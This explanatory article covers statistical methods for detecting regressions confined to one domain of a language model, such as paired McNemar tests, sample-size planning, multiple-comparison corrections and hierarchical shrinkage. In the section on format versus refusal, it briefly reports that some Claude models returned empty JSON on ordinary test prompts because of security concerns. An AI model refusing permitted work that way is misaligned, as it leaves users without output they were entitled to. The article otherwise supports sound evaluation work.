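# Detecting capability losses in one domain when a model's overall score stays stable

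## How a stable average can hide a loss in one domain

Developers often change large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They release new versions and, between releases, adjust the hardware, instructions and settings through which customers reach the models. Any of these changes can make a model worse at one kind of work, such as tax law or answering in Swahili, while its overall test results hold steady or rise. A regression is a drop in performance compared with an earlier version, or with the same service at an earlier date. A regression confined to some kinds of request is called selective degradation, and it can be accidental or deliberate. It is hard to notice mainly because developers publish, and buyers compare, average scores.

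Those figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking each answer. Answers are marked by comparing them with a key, running the model's code, or having a second model judge them. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy as the expected mark on an item drawn at random from a population of tasks, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The share of a benchmark's N items that the model gets right is an estimate of this accuracy. If the true accuracy is γ, the variance of the estimate is γ(1 − γ)/N, so for a model with 70% accuracy, an estimate from 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

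### How a loss cancels out

An aggregate score is a single figure that averages results over many items or several benchmarks. Underneath it lie slices, subsets of items that share a feature such as a subject, a task type or a language. Take slices that do not overlap and together cover the whole test, with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The aggregate is

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

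and, if the weights stay the same from one version to the next, its change is

ΔA = w₁Δs₁ + w₂Δs₂ + … + wₙΔsₙ

Suppose a slice with 1% of the weight loses 30 points. The aggregate then falls by 0.3 points (0.01 × 30), and if the other 99% of the test improves by about 0.3 points on average, the aggregate stays the same. On a benchmark of 1,000 equally weighted items, this happens when the model loses three right answers among the slice's ten items and gains three among the other 990. Even without that gain, a drop of 0.3 points is about a fifth of the standard error worked out above, and few leaderboard readers would give it any thought. If the model's score on the slice fell from 100% to 0%, the aggregate would still fall by only one point.

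Whoever builds an aggregate score has to choose its weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes a widely quoted aggregate called the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks in four categories, each category worth 25%. One benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 15% of the index and 70 tasks, of which eight come from the earth sciences. Those eight make up about 1.7% of the index, so a 30-point loss on them would lower it by half a point. Each Terminal-Bench-Science task weighs about 64 times as much as a question in AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test whose 3,000 questions share 10% of the index for accuracy. That ratio mostly reflects how many items each test has. Languages other than English have essentially no weight, since the index is primarily in English and the company scores multilingual ability separately.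 A model could therefore lose all its ability in Swahili without changing its rank. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes further indexes for law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights, so the same change to a model could raise one index and lower another.

The identity holds only if the weights stay fixed and the scores are plain averages. The weights change when the makers of an index revise it. Artificial Analysis dropped a benchmark of occupational tasks in version 5.0, for example, so a comparison across that revision mixes changes in the model with changes in the index. AA-Briefcase, worth 15% of the index, reports an Elo rating rather than an average. That rating is computed from head-to-head comparisons between models, so the sum can't be extended to the benchmark's individual tasks.

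In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested successive OpenAI models on 500 items from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level knowledge, running each item 50 times. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the overall score rose from 63.4% to 65.7%, while the score on Military Science fell from 54.5% to 27.0%. Because only four of the 500 items cover that subject, the fall lowered the overall score by just 0.22 points, and a 24-point gain on six law items added 0.29. This does not prove that GPT-5.5 knows less about military matters, since a single question that goes from always right to always wrong lowers a four-item score by 25 points. The 50 repetitions give a reliable measure of performance on those four questions but don't show how the model would do on others.

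Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that go unseen because nobody has set up the right measurement. A loss offset by gains elsewhere in the average is often the second kind, because a tester who has kept the item-level results can regroup them by subject. However, a subject may have too few items to support a conclusion, as the Military Science figure shows.

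### Changed, worse, and where

It helps to ask separately whether a model has changed, whether it has got worse, and where, because answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

A change in the model is the easiest thing to look for. If a service returns different text for the same request, or gives different probabilities for the next word, something may have changed. But a flip, where a test item is scored differently before and after a suspected change, is weak evidence by itself. Kübler and colleagues found that flips often occur when nobody has altered the model. A real change can also leave accuracy nearly the same. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

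To tell whether a model has got worse, a tester needs to know which items the old and new versions each answered correctly, and in which direction each result changed. If more answers changed from right to wrong (negative flips) than from wrong to right, and the difference is larger than chance would produce, that is evidence that the model has got worse. A paired test on the same items can check whether the difference is that large.

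Finding where a model got worse requires splitting the test into slices, each with fewer items and a wider margin of error than the whole. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) grouped 25 prompts by the kind of problem a failure would cause and ran them on several of Anthropic's Claude models. Performance on code for database queries and authentication was mostly stable across models, while performance on tasks requiring output in JSON, a strict data format, varied more. They ran each prompt three to five times by hand and set their thresholds by intuition, so the study illustrates the method but does not measure how often such losses occur.

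Evidence on the three questions comes partly from researchers, who alter models on purpose and check whether a test detects the damage, compare successive versions item by item, or score live services over months. Some users also keep private tests, and developers' incident reports explain causes that outsiders can rarely see.

### Where the causes act

A loss can originate in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets (not the weights in an average). A new version usually has different weights, and training doesn't guarantee that it keeps every old skill. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge whether a document fits a search query, found that a new version can improve overall and still get wrong some judgments that the old one got right. Minor updates could be steadier than major ones. For nearly all the model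 families, one way of asking the question produced far more regressions than another, so the extent of the loss depends on the prompt as well as the new weights.

Compression also changes the model, though without new training. Quantisation, the common form, stores numbers with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and more cheaply. When Kübler and colleagues quantised part of the computation in Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, average accuracy over several datasets fell by 0.79%. They showed statistically that this drop was not noise, though one so small is easy to dismiss.

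Serving bugs degrade a model's answers without changing its weights. Three such bugs affected Anthropic's service in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reports that one, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, and another affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on each hardware platform, so two users could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

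Changes to the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places ahead of the user's request, or to the default settings can also cause a loss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a change to each in its coding tool. In March 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. In April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. The evaluations it ran before release showed no harm from the instruction, but in a broader set run after complaints, scores dropped by 3% on one evaluation.

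The last group of causes depends on what the user asks. Refusal rules make a model decline some requests. In a fallback, the provider passes a flagged request to a different and usually weaker model. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers send such requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still led the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis (2026) with that fallback in place. A conditional intervention changes the model's behaviour only for requests or users that a rule or classifier picks out, and it can be invisible to the user. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's plan to weaken Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development without telling the user. Before reversing the plan, Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the system card passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and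 Mythos 5*. Even a total loss of quality on that share of traffic would lower an average over all traffic by 0.03 points.

A test can detect a change only if it uses the part of the system that changed. Anthropic's changes to its coding tool did not affect the API, the interface through which programs call the model directly, so a tester who ran benchmarks through the API would have found nothing wrong. Inferring the cause from a symptom is even harder. Chishti and colleagues note that new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system and randomness can all look alike to a customer.

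### Lost ability, broken format and refusal

A score can also fall even when the model is as capable as before. The model may give the right answer in a format that the marking program rejects, or it may decline to answer. Xu and Wu therefore sorted every response into one of six categories: correct, wrong, format failure, refusal, truncation (an answer cut off) and API error.

The sorting mattered on IFBench, a test of whether models follow exact instructions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol the score fell by 3.9 points. Out of 15,000 responses per model, the counts were:

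| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 9,696 | 9,111 |
| Wrong | 4,528 | 4,534 |
| Format failure | 771 | 1,352 |
| Refusal | 5 | 3 |

Nearly all the lost answers were format failures. The drop shrinks to 0.04 points under the benchmark's looser marking, which tolerates differences in surface formatting. Whether this is a real regression depends on how the output is used. A person may not notice a stray heading, but it may break a program that expects a fixed format. Xu and Wu therefore count a reply that software cannot parse as a failure.

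Some failures are hard to categorize. In the tests by Chishti and colleagues, some Claude models returned empty JSON because of security concerns, which is a refusal that looks like a formatting error. A deliberately weakened answer would be harder to classify because it is complete and well formed. A marking program would mark it wrong, just like an unintentional mistake.

### Why the same model gives different answers

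Variation from one run to the next complicates all of these comparisons. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token at each step. The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

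In practice it often does not, because computers round numbers. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where the leading token had a probability of 49.75% in one run and the runner-up had 43.91%. In another run, the first token had 46.64% and the second had 46.65%, which reversed their order. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too.

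Explanations differ for why the order of additions varies. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is mostly irrelevant for language models, since the usual operations give identical results when repeated on identical inputs. But servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which no single user can see or control. In a persuasive experiment, a thousand identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, all the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that fixes the order of additions whatever the batch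 size, all thousand texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that took the standard software 26.

Most such differences are harmless, but they do affect scores. Yuan and colleagues ran small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, compared with 1.04 points on the larger MATH500 set. Small rounding differences can grow more over long chains of reasoning, and each changed answer has a larger effect on the score when a test has few items. Both effects apply to a narrow slice of hard reasoning problems.

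*Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four sources of variation: rounding, deliberate sampling, silent updates by the provider, and expert routing, in which a model sends each token through only some of its internal sub-networks. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the sampling, and users cannot do this on several current models. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, and Xu and Wu report that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not accept it. Partly for this reason, Xu and Wu asked each model every question 50 times. With only one answer from each version, their item-level test could not have confirmed any of the 457 reliable changes it found.

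## Testing whether one known domain has got worse

A tester might be worried about one domain, such as tax law, and choose a set of test items before seeing any results. The old and new versions of the model each answer every item once, and the new version scores lower. To judge whether the gap reflects a real loss, the tester needs to know how often two equally good versions would produce a gap that large.

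### Comparing two scores on the same items

If each version had answered its own random sample of N items, the variance of the difference between their scores would be the sum of the two variances. At an accuracy of about 50%, each score has a variance of 0.25/N, so the difference would have a variance of 0.5/N. But both versions answered the same items, and an item that defeats one version usually defeats the other. The variance of the difference is therefore

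Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two versions tend to succeed and fail together. A tester who leaves it out gets too wide a margin of error and may dismiss a real loss as noise.

Statisticians have long known this. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI researchers to analyse the difference between the two models' scores on each item, rather than the two overall scores. He called the gain in precision "free" because it takes no extra answers. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, as in his worked example, the formula above gives half the variance that the formula for independent samples gives.

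Pairing reduces the variance more when the two versions are more similar. For a model and its compressed copy, Kübler and colleagues give typical figures of near 50% accuracy, with about 10% of items flipping between right and wrong. The variance of the difference is then about 0.1/N, a fifth of the value from the formula that treats the two scores as independent, so that formula overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Pairing helps less when the models are different. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to γ(1 − γ)/N, where γ is the accuracy. At 50% accuracy that is 0.25/N, half the variance under independence.

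Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found a still smaller saving when comparing six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five of the 15 comparisons were significant with or without it. The fivefold saving is therefore realistic for an unannounced change to an existing model, but probably not for a new generation.

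### Counting losses and gains

With one answer per item from each version, every item falls into one of four cells:

| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **New version right** | d | c (gains) |
| **New version wrong** | b (losses) | a |

The old version's accuracy is (b + d)/N and the new version's is (c + d)/N. Subtracting one from the other removes d, and the drop in accuracy is

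δ = (b − c)/N

The drop depends only on the b + c flips, the items that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the two versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

Quinn McNemar built a test on this fact in 1947. He compared (b − c)²/(b + c) with a standard distribution that is accurate when there are many flips. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that is one-sided, meaning it looks only for losses. The tester calculates the probability that a fair coin, tossed b + c times, would come up heads at least b times. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad when nothing has changed. If it is below 5%, the tester reports a loss. Whenever the new version has scored lower, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one.

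Suppose 20 tax-law items flip. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses about 2.1% of the time, so 15 losses and five gains would count as evidence of a loss. It gives 14 or more heads 5.8% of the time, so 14 losses and six gains would not. With four flips or fewer, the test can never detect a loss, because even four heads in a row has a 6.25% probability. On the eight earth-science tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a model would have to lose at least five tasks before the test could detect a loss.

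The exact test is also stricter than intended, because the number of losses is a whole number and the tester can rarely set the false alarm rate at exactly 5% and has to accept a lower one. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the actual rate of the two-sided test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. It averaged 2.0%, and only 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer. This strictness makes the test miss more real losses. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in these scenarios. In the tax-law example, 14 losses out of 20 flips have a mid-p value of 3.9%, which is low enough to report a loss. The mid-p test seems the better choice for a small slice, although only the exact test guarantees a false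 alarm rate of no more than 5%.

### How many items a slice needs

If nothing has changed, the standard error of the measured drop is √(p/N), where p is the flip rate, (b + c)/N. Dividing the true drop by this standard error gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = √(N/p) × δ

For a 5% false alarm rate, the tester reports a loss when the measured drop is more than 1.645 standard errors. If the true drop were exactly that size, the measured drop would fall short about half the time. To catch the loss 80% of the time, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the ratio equal to 1.645 + 0.84 and solving for N gives

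N = p × (1.645 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 6.2p/δ²

The table gives the approximate number of items needed to detect three sizes of drop. The figures in the last column apply when each version answers a separate sample of that size and accuracy is about 50%.

| True drop | Same items, 10% flip | Same items, 20% flip | Separate samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 250 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 3,100 | 7,700 |
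| 1 point | 6,200 | 12,350 | 30,900 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions. Few benchmarks have 1,550 questions on one narrow subject, so a test that asks each question once will usually miss a loss of a point or two there. Asking each question several times helps because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers.

The formula uses a smooth approximation and slightly overstates the exact test's power. With 250 items and 25 flips, a five-point drop means that about three in four flips are losses. The exact test requires at least 18 losses out of 25, which happens about 73% of the time. The mid-p version requires at least 17, which happens about 85% of the time.

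A tester also has to guess the flip rate before running the test. Kübler and colleagues point out that this is why nobody can say in general how many items it takes to detect a 0.2-point drop. For a drop of fixed size, more flips make detection harder, because the same surplus of losses has to stand out against more random variation. Running the unchanged model twice on the same slice gives a sensible guess. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, using 40 hard maths and programming problems at a temperature of 0.7. The two runs gave the same outcome on only 31 of the 40 problems, a flip rate of 22.5% with no change to the model. At that rate, detecting a five-point drop takes about 560 items.

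Miller's sample-size formula also covers scores that are not simply right or wrong. It replaces the flip rate with the variance of the difference in item difficulty between the two models, plus the variance of each model's answers to a given item. For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per item from each model, these terms add up to the flip rate when there is no real drop. His formula is two-sided, so it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645. Assuming a total variance of 1/9 per question, he finds that detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions. He suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, but a single domain within such a benchmark would have far fewer.

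A non-significant result does not show that the model is as good as before. Kaplan therefore chooses in advance the smallest loss that would matter, and calls two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the new version loses five correct answers and gains five on 100 tax-law items, the measured drop is zero, but the 90% interval runs from about −5 to +5 points. The tester could rule out a ten-point loss but not a four-point one.

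### The test on compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tried their method on open models, using six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. They first changed how Llama-3.1 8B was served in four ways that should in theory make no difference: a plain rerun, different serving software, one chip instead of eight, and an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items flipped, and the test flagged none of the changes. They then tested compressed versions. The table shows a selection of the results. Each p-value comes from a single test that pools all the benchmarks, and a negative drop is an improvement.

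| Model and change | Items flipped | Losses | Gains | Drop (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, plain rerun | 1.31% | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, older chip | 2.73% | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | 8.71% | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention | 9.03% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention | 4.18% | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

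Attention is the part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. The evidence that 8-bit attention harmed the 8B model is very strong, because the drop of 0.79 points is more than four times the paired standard error of 0.19 points. The independent formula would have given a standard error of about 0.44 points, and the same drop would have looked marginal.

The paper's claim to detect losses of 0.3% rests on the result for the 70B model, which is much less certain. Besides pooling the benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues combined them in two other ways, which gave p-values of 0.046 and 0.076. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was lower in their simulations. They also tested 13 altered models, so one p-value of 0.025 is only modest evidence.

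In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were in MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems where the model writes out long solutions. MATH had a flip rate of 6.6%, while four of the other five benchmarks had no flips. Someone who planned a mathematics test using the average rate of 1.3% would have greatly underestimated the flip rate, so anyone testing a single slice should measure the rate on that slice.

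Another 8-bit version of the 8B model lost 0.11 points overall, with a pooled p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 of its answers changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. A fair coin tossed 21 times lands heads 17 or more times about 0.4% of the time. This would be good evidence of a loss if the tester had chosen GPQA beforehand, but it is weaker if they picked it from six benchmarks after seeing the results, because any of the six could have produced a lopsided count by chance.

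### Whether flips alone show damage

Kübler and colleagues wrote partly in reply to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which argued that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compressed several open models in six ways and found that accuracy on seven benchmarks usually stayed within two points of the original, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. They reasoned that a compressed model is supposed to stand in for the original, so testers should measure how far its behaviour has moved, and that measuring the flip rate takes little compute.

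They also explained why losses and gains nearly cancel. On a four-option question, a right answer that changes must become wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has roughly one chance in three of becoming right. But wrong answers change more often, because the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices tends to be smaller when it is wrong. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this gap averaged 0.76 when Llama-2 70B was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression to four bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

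The disagreement is about what a high flip rate implies. Kübler and colleagues object that two points is an arbitrary threshold for a negligible loss, and that many smaller drops are real when tested with proper statistics. They add that there is no natural flip rate to test against, because even plain reruns produce flips. Their best evidence is the pair of 8B models in the table above. The two have almost the same flip rate, but one lost 199 more correct answers than it gained, while the other gained 11 more than it lost. A rule that flagged any model with more than 5% flips would have flagged both, but passed the 70B model with 8-bit attention. The 5% rule is Kübler and colleagues' reading of a remark by Dutta and colleagues, who never proposed it as a formal test and describe flips as "only a warning".

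Kübler and colleagues are right on the narrow question, since a high flip rate shows that a model has changed, not that it has got worse. But Dutta and colleagues also found a loss that a test of benchmark accuracy can't detect. They gave the models 80 two-part conversations and had GPT-4 mark the replies out of ten. The four-bit version of Llama-2 70B scored 7.02 against 7.43 for the original, although its MMLU accuracy was within a point. When they read the replies, they found that it ignored instructions more often. For instance, it didn't open a story with the sentence it was given. So a model can get worse at writing, which the benchmark doesn't cover, while keeping its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

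This evidence is only suggestive. They reported no margins of error for those marks, and some compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than the originals, which they attributed to noise in GPT-4's marking. Kaplan later used 220 prompts and a marking model that he had calibrated on two runs of the unaltered model. He found a four-bit version of a 7B Qwen model equivalent to the original to within 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Both findings can be true because the models and compression methods differ.

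Measures of change have since become finer. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that a model and its compressed copy give to every possible next token. In one case, accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.84% of answers flipped, while 56% of the probability moved to different tokens. They acknowledge that such shifts alone do not show that a model has become less correct.

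### Leaving out items that never flip

Since only flips affect the result, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. Removing items on which both versions agree doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, because the drop grows in proportion as the sample shrinks. The smaller test therefore takes less compute without losing power.

To find the questions worth keeping, the researchers ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, at a temperature of 0.3. They dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which cut the test from 12,032 questions to 6,807. The smaller set kept 89% of the flips caused by 8-bit attention and 86% of those from a 4-bit version.

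The method assumes that real damage falls on the same items as random noise. That is plausible for mild compression, which disturbs every calculation slightly. It is a poor assumption for a serving bug or a new refusal rule, which could make the model fail items it had always got right. A test for selective degradation should probably keep many of those items. Accuracy on a trimmed set also means little by itself, since the easiest and hardest questions are gone.

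### Items that share a source

All of this assumes that items are independent, but benchmark items often are not. Several questions may refer to the same passage, be variants of one template, or be translations of one another. If a model no longer understands a passage about capital gains, it may get all five questions about it wrong, and the coin-toss calculation would count this as five independent losses.

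Miller measured the effect on the standard errors of single scores for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. It was 1.88 times the naive one on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

The standard rule of thumb multiplies the variance by the design effect

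1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this against real results. With 100 school maths problems from 100 different templates, the score varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones. Programming tasks from the same software project had much less in common, with a correlation of about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

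These figures describe one model's score, and the effect on a comparison can be smaller. If a template is hard for both versions, its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. What matters is whether the changes cluster, and a tester can check that by counting losses and gains within each source. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers with those of their relatives, uses a version of McNemar's test that Durkalski and colleagues designed for such data. For sources with equal numbers of items, it comes down to

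z = Σ(bₖ − cₖ) / √Σ(bₖ − cₖ)²

where bₖ and cₖ are the losses and gains within source k. If every item has its own source, this is the square root of McNemar's original statistic. Now take the 15 losses and five gains from before. If all 20 flips come from different sources, z is 2.2, well past the threshold of 1.645. If they come from four passages, three with five losses each and one with five gains, z is 1.0 and there is no case for a loss.

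Corrections of this kind become unreliable when a narrow slice draws on only a few sources, as it often does. Qiu tried a similar method that estimates the error by resampling whole sources. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With a single project they never contained it, because one source gives no information about how sources differ. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark. Someone still building a tax-law test is safer writing a few questions on each of many cases than many questions on a few cases.

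## Finding a damaged domain among many

After an unannounced change to a service, usually nobody knows which kind of work has suffered. Splitting a large benchmark into slices and running the paired test on each one is the obvious way to look, but testing many slices makes false alarms likely. If nothing has changed and each of 50 independent slices has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and on average 2.5 slices would look damaged.

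### The price of testing every slice

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. With 50 slices and a 5% threshold, the tester reports a loss only if its p-value is below 0.1%. The chance of any false alarm across all 50 is then at most 5%, even if the slices are related.

This makes real losses much harder to detect. In the sample-size formula, 1.645 becomes 3.09, so detecting a five-point drop with a 10% flip rate takes about 620 items per slice instead of 250, or about 31,000 items in all. With only 250 items per slice, the tester would catch the loss about 28% of the time, by the same approximation. The exact test can never flag small slices with nine flips or fewer, because even nine heads in a row have a probability of 0.2%, which is too high.

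Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the slices reported. The tester finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × r/50, and reports the r slices with the smallest p-values.

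Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, compare the methods on data from a programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites. The programme's effect on children's test scores was significant at seven sites with uncorrected tests, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

The looser methods help when the damage is widespread. If ten of 50 slices have got worse, the tenth-smallest p-value only has to be below 1% under Benjamini–Hochberg, which takes about 400 items per slice. If only one slice has got worse, its p-value usually has to be below 0.1% (0.05/50) under all three methods, so the looser ones save almost no items.

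### One verdict from several benchmarks

A less demanding approach is to test whether anything has got worse, and only then look for where. Kübler and colleagues propose three rules for the first step, each giving one p-value for a whole set of benchmarks.

The pooled rule adds up the losses and gains across all benchmarks and runs a single McNemar test on the totals. Every item has the same weight, so the result does not depend on how the tester divides the items. However, gains on one benchmark cancel losses on another, as they do in an aggregate score.

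The max-drop rule looks for the single worst benchmark. For each one, the tester computes

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

where b and c are its losses and gains, and keeps the largest value. A computer then tosses a fair coin for every flip on every benchmark, finds the largest z, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated maxima at least as large as the observed one. (The body of the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its pseudocode is correct.)

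Fisher's method starts from a separate p-value for each of the T benchmarks and combines them as

χ² = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

If nothing has changed, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Several weak signs of damage can add up to a significant result even if none is convincing alone.

Kübler and colleagues compared the rules on simulated data with up to 20 benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 items each and a 10% flip rate. When nothing had changed, each rule raised false alarms about 5% of the time or less. The pooled rule was best at detecting a loss of 0.4 points on every benchmark, and max drop was best at detecting a loss of 1.6 points on a single benchmark. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

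Under the normal approximation, with 20 benchmarks of 5,250 items each (the average size in the simulations), the pooled rule would detect the widespread loss about 99% of the time and max drop would detect it about 45% of the time. For the isolated loss, the rates are about 21% for the pooled rule and 81% for max drop. Adding unaffected benchmarks makes the isolated loss harder to detect, especially for the pooled rule.

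A real example is the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B that did worse on GPQA. The pooled rule missed the loss, partly because the model got 25 more MMLU-Pro questions right than the original did, but the max-drop and Fisher p-values were both about 0.013. This is decent evidence of a loss that the average hid, although a Bonferroni correction across all 13 altered models would require a p-value below 0.004. Testing both models on new graduate-level science questions could settle whether the loss is real.

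### Borrowing strength from other slices

The corrections above leave each slice's measured drop as it is and demand stronger evidence before the tester believes it. Gelman and colleagues prefer to change the estimates themselves. They use a hierarchical model, which treats the true drops in the slices as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The tester estimates both from all the slices together. For a slice with a measured drop y and a standard error s, the estimated true drop is

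(μ/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

A slice's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and the overall mean. The noisier the slice, the closer its estimate moves to the mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling.

A well-known example is a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college entrance test, at eight schools. The largest raw effect was a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15. Because there was little evidence that the schools really differed, the hierarchical model reduced that estimate to 11. Gelman and colleagues also simulated 1,000 similar studies in which the true differences were small. Ordinary comparisons between pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and 37% of the significant differences had the wrong sign. With the hierarchical model, the figures were 5% and 11%.

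AI evaluators have begun to use such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for tests with a nested structure and expensive runs. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), estimates for subdomains with few observations draw on data from others in the same domain, while estimates for subdomains with many observations rely mainly on their own data. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) saves compute by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

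Shrinkage can also hide the kind of loss a tester is looking for. For example, with 50 slices of 250 items and a 10% flip rate, each measured drop has a standard error of two points. If one slice has lost seven points and the other 49 have not changed, the true drops have a mean of 0.14 points and a standard deviation of 0.98, so the damaged slice's own data get only 19% of the weight. Its measured drop of seven points shrinks to an estimate of about 1.5, with a 95% interval that includes zero. A Bonferroni test would have flagged this slice, because seven points is 3.5 standard errors.

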